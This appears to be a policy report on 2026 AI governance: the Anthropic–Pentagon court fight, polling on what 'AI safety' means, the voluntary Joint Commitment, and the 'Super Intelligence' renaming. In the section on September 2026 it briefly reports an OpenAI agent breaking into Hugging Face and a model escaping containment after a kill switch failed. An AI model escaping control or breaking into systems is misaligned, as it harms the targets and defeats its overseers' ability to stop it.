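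Anthropic did not win on every point. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that judges may review national security decisions but argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

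### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The 2018 law is broader, and the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the words "any person" and "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

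The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not persuade the judges, who reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. They also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

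On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only deceptive and subversive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions. Under a broader reading, she warned, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

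The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so both courts could be right about the wording of the statutes. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Judge Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings, which look much more like punishment. But both designations relied on the same four-page memo, in which Michael gave Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason.

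The majority's reading also applies to other developers, since every developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. The law still requires the secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security, but suppliers have little protection if courts defer to his judgement on that point. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

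### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Kevin Frazier also criticizes the ruling in Lawfare's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, saying the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of it although Congress's words show that it had different threats in mind.

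The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

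The government hasn't consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with the company. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

### What rivals and their employees did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. The government later cited the memo as evidence of his hostility, although The Information published it only after Hegseth had signed the designation.

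Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, acting in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. Their own employers could face the same choice as Anthropic if they set a limit the Pentagon disliked.

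Former security officials were also prominent among Anthropic's supporters. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed briefs, as did former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology. Small majorities in the institute's survey had favoured limits close to Anthropic's two. In the appeals court, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The dispute therefore didn't simply divide Silicon Valley from the security establishment, though this support doesn't settle the legal question.

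### The state's case and the developer's case

Elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters, legislatures and courts for how their armed forces use force. A supplier that forbids a lawful operation is replacing the government's decision with its own. Differing limits would also cause practical trouble, since a commander whose software contains five companies' models might have to check five sets of terms before acting. A military that relies on a model for years also needs to know that the next version will still do the job.

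A developer can reply that it knows where its model fails and that nobody should make it sell the model for a use it considers unsafe. Aircraft makers tell air forces how much weight a plane can carry, and no one calls that a veto. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons resembles such a limit, since the company's stated reason was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have agreed on a test and dropped the ban once a model passed.

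The surveillance limit is different because Anthropic's main objection would apply even to a model that worked perfectly, though the company also worried that Claude might collect too much. A developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority to decide how much a government may watch its citizens, and if the law is out of date, Congress is the proper body to change it. But Congress may take years, and a company doesn't need special authority to decline a job it thinks is wrong.

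The risk of concentrated power, which worried the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, supports both sides of this debate. It is a reason to keep a few executives from setting military policy, but also to worry about a government that can monitor millions of people without thousands of willing officials.

When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She took the model's unpredictability as support for the Pentagon's wish to exclude it. But that unpredictability equally supports Anthropic's argument that such a model should not be given control of a weapon.

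The state has a strong case for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for a ban that extended to contractors' unrelated business. If a government punishes developers for describing their models' limits, they may stop doing so, and its own testing offices don't have the staff to find those limits without help.

### What the rules already say

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban them. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive because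 it is department policy, not a statute. Anthropic's contract would have imposed a limit that the Pentagon could not change alone.

Trump added another standard in June 2026 with NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". The government sets all of these, so the memorandum supports the Pentagon's view of who sets the limits. But the reliability requirement also supports Anthropic's objection, because if Claude can't choose targets dependably, the requirement rules out that use even if the contract allows it.

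No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A binding text could limit autonomous weapons regardless of which company supplied the model, but American law would still govern surveillance of Americans.

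## What does the public take "AI safety" to mean, and who trusts it?

Americans seem to understand "AI safety" as protection from almost any harm AI might do, including harm to jobs and children, though pollsters have rarely asked them what the term means. Large majorities support safety rules for AI. Most distrust the leaders of AI companies, and few trust either political party to handle the technology. In 2025 the term became a partisan issue in Washington, but voters were much less divided over it than politicians were.

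### How one term came to cover so much

*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of UK AISI, dates the term "AI safety" to around 2015. People who feared that AI might cause human extinction wanted their work to look respectable, so they adopted a name that also covered problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

The name "AI safety" attracted researchers with other interests. Yarin Gal, the British institute's other founding research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Others had promoted "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" no longer conveyed their main concern. Some people also counted research on fairness and accountability as "short-term" safety, although most of it belonged to a separate field, AI ethics.

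The meaning widened again with chatbots, because developers trying to make early language models safe made reducing racial and gender bias a major goal. Social media companies already used "trust and safety" for the departments that remove abusive posts, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 deals largely with illegal content and protecting children. British ministers also included bias and misinformation in AI safety when they set up UK AISI.

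People who disliked one of these meanings often came to distrust the whole field. According to the blog post, accelerationists (who want AI to develop as fast as possible) and AI ethicists each mistook safety researchers for the other group. An ethicist who took "safety" to mean preventing extinction might suspect a distraction from harm that AI was already doing, while a conservative who took it to mean content moderation might suspect censorship.

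The post accuses the Trump administration and technology interests of exploiting this confusion. By associating safety with "wokeness", they could also dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Its author isn't sure how well this worked, but thinks it led some people to switch to the term "AI security".

### Vance's speech and the partisan label

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and he warned against heavy regulation and the use of AI for censorship. The next week, the administration's mass firings of recent hires included staff at the American AI Safety Institute. Most of the institute's employees were new, so it was unclear whether officials objected to their work or found them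 easy to dismiss.

A former Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that knowing less about the most powerful models would eventually be dangerous.

Soon after the speech, Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* explained why safety advocates were losing influence. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so experts could recommend precautions while explaining it to them. This helped persuade the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to set up UK AISI. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and many Republicans associated safety with Biden. Politicians could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a contested California AI bill.

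Leicht thought AI safety was associated with Democrats strongly enough to provoke Republican retaliation but too weakly for Democrats to make it a priority. Safety rules did well in polls, but AI safety wasn't among the issues voters cared about most, so politicians could ignore it. A serious accident might change that, but he warned advocates not to count on one that was large enough to alarm people and small enough to recover from.

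### Who gains from safety rules?

Some critics say AI companies promote safety rules to keep out competitors. Vance said in Paris that when a dominant company asks for such rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

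An exemption like that addresses the complaint that the law burdens start-ups, but not the worry that large companies will help decide what counts as safe. That worry matters more when these companies also choose the people who check them.

Critics also object to the field's donors. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that this gave people preoccupied with distant catastrophes too much influence and helped the leading AI companies. The foundation had given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

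Supporters can reply that Congress has relied on outside fellowships for decades because it has few technical staff, and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. The funding isn't evidence that the fellows' warnings were wrong. But if many of the advisers available to Congress come through one network of donors, members of Congress may hear too few other views, even if every fellow is honest.

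Some people inside the field share part of this concern. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and awarding grants. He didn't accuse its members of selfishness, and accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power. But outsiders can't easily check stated motives, so they tend to resist anyone who seems to be gathering influence. He recommended more work to inform the public and to prevent any group from gaining too much power over AI.

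One reader later objected that this advice underestimated American polarization. The reader thought any issue that becomes prominent enough will divide the parties, however modestly its advocates behave.

### September 2026 and the Joint Commitment

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI. The public had also learned more about the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and a kill switch failed, in a story linked from its article *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

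On 29 September, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. That day Trump met the heads of several AI companies and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that Gan expected to have little effect on the pace of AI development. The six companies that signed it promised to:

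- monitor their models' abilities and alignment;
- give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- have outsiders assess these controls;
- have an independent committee of the board review the results.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". TechSpot notes that it apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators and doesn't require them to publish the findings. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the agreement as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves some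 questions open.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for AI companies, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December each company is to form an internal team to monitor "model safety", hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held its first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

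The accord gives companies a way to earn trust, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the auditor's report may stay secret. That won't satisfy anyone who already suspects regulatory capture. Less than two years after Vance dismissed talk of safety, the White House was using the word itself when it asked companies to set up safety teams.

### When "AI" became "Super Intelligence"

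On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

The order defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. This definition would include an email spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

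The change creates a practical problem for safety researchers, who use "superintelligence" only for AI beyond human ability. The most dangerous systems are harder to regulate separately when they share an official name with all other AI. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence. Taken literally, using the federal government's meaning of the word, that ban would also cover spam filters.

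The new term has spread unevenly. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about an AI supply-chain initiative, and half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. Trump described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models close to real superintelligence.

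Journalists haven't followed the official names closely either. In November 2026 an Associated Press headline described CAISSI as "the US center for AI safety", 17 months after the centre dropped "safety" from its name. In December LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* used "safety" for ten British principles about "responsible development". Readers unaware of the renamings may still recognise "AI safety".

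### Concern was high before September

People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it or ever using the term "AI safety". Polls often measure only one of these things.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

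September's news may not have changed general attitudes much. In a late-September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63% had told Pew Research Center that it was advancing "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). Pew also let people answer "not sure", so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no jump. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53%.

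AI accidents may have made warnings about AI more believable without making many more people worried. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, found in its first round of research that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A message citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced many liberals but not conservatives, so in the next round the firm used the Hugging Face incident, whose credibility doesn't depend on the reputation of the person describing it (Engagious, 2026).

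### Few people trust the messengers

Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This is a problem for safety advocates because company leaders give some of the best-known warnings. Someone who thinks Altman is exaggerating to sell his product may dismiss the same warning from a university researcher.

The public has little more trust in politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than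 the GOP*.

These questions concern politicians, companies and the government, not safety researchers or testing institutes. The closest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans favoured authorising the federal AI testing office. But respondents could support the office without trusting its staff or knowing its name.

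### What people probably mean by "safety"

Most pollsters use "safety" without defining it, so the answers may reflect very different worries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

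That result is consistent with the high level of concern about human survival. Many people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject, but a threat to their job or child is more likely to make them act. The result also supports Leicht's point that approval in a poll is not the same as political pressure.

### Safety rules or a lead over China?

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules often say the rules would help China, so pollsters have asked voters to choose between safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, that asked about rules for "AI safety and data security". Quinnipiac asked about "independent safety standards". Neither question, as reported, mentioned China.

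The polling company Change Research did mention the prospect of China leading in AI, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. An older survey by the conservative polling project America's New Majority Project mentioned it too, and asked people for their preference again after they had considered it.

| Poll | People asked | Cost of safety in the question | Answers |
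|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Slower development | 80% would keep the rules, 9% preferred speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Slower development | 86% supported the standards, 9% opposed them |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority wanted stricter rules |
| Politico, reported by Goddard, September 2026 | Americans | Slowing down and potentially falling behind | Split |
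| America's New Majority Project | US voters | The threat of Chinese leadership | 50% preferred limits, 33% preferred speed |

Support for safety appears very high when it would only mean delay, and lower when it would mean losing a national lead. The polls used different questions and samples, so differences between them could have other causes. The last poll is useful because it asked the same voters twice. Their support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered China, but limits still had more support.

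Most people don't put American leadership in AI first. In June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, far below the share who wanted human control. But Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Many voters want both leadership and human control, and are divided only when they have to choose between them.

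The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policies that combined several features, to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people in every country preferred safety to innovation. Across the seven countries combined, they also preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, which is close to the opposite of the Joint Commitment.

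### Does "security" sell better than "safety"?

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% of respondents supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 59% supported federal national-security testing. Safety testing had more support among both Republicans (72% to 65%) and Democrats (72% to 56%). The comparison is rough, but if the word "safety" had come to put off Republican voters, they should have supported safety testing less than national-security testing.

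But the questions differed in more than that word. The safety question proposed compulsory tests, while the national-security question, which the AI Policy Institute (2026) published separately, described government experts working with companies and listed dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys.

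Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), found more support for national-security testing. In May, 76% of the 750 Republican voters in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) supported it. The question told them that President Trump was considering the plan, which may explain much of the gap between this figure and the 65% of Republicans who supported such testing a month later. If so, Republicans care more about who proposes a test than about what it is called.

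A poll could measure how much the word alone matters to voters by asking half of a random sample about "safety testing" and the other half about "security testing", and keeping everything else the same. No public poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### Should advocates change the word?

The case for "security" is strongest when the audience is a government. A reader of Leicht's essay distinguished safety, which is about the harm "we" might do to others, from security, which is about the harm others might do to "us". Competing states care more about the second. The British institute's experience also suggests that a government may pay for alignment research under a security label.

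Leicht himself doubted that a new label would be enough. If advocates ask for the same policies under a new name, officials will notice and want to know what has changed. He thought advocates would have to drop some of their demands before a new name could help them. That is a lot to give up, particularly if they have to stop warning about a race between states to make the change convincing.

The language of security can also make regulation harder. Abiri argues that when politicians treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they turn an ordinary policy choice into a question of national survival. Scholars call this securitization. It can bring money and urgency, but it also makes secrecy easier to justify and makes anyone who wants to slow down look disloyal.

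The word "security" also leaves out much of what people want protection from. A spy agency has no obvious reason to study whether a chatbot harms children or an algorithm rejects job applicants unfairly, and Britain's institute stopped planning work on bias when it changed its name. Advocates who talk about "security" instead of "safety" may get officials' attention but no longer address the issues that matter most to voters.

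"Security" is an accurate word for concerns about stolen models and cyberattacks, but it is too narrow a name for the whole field, and the available polls provide no evidence that voters prefer it. Some governments now use both words. In November 2026 the Dutch government published *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint diplomatic statement named after the city where Vance had dismissed talk of safety 21 months earlier.
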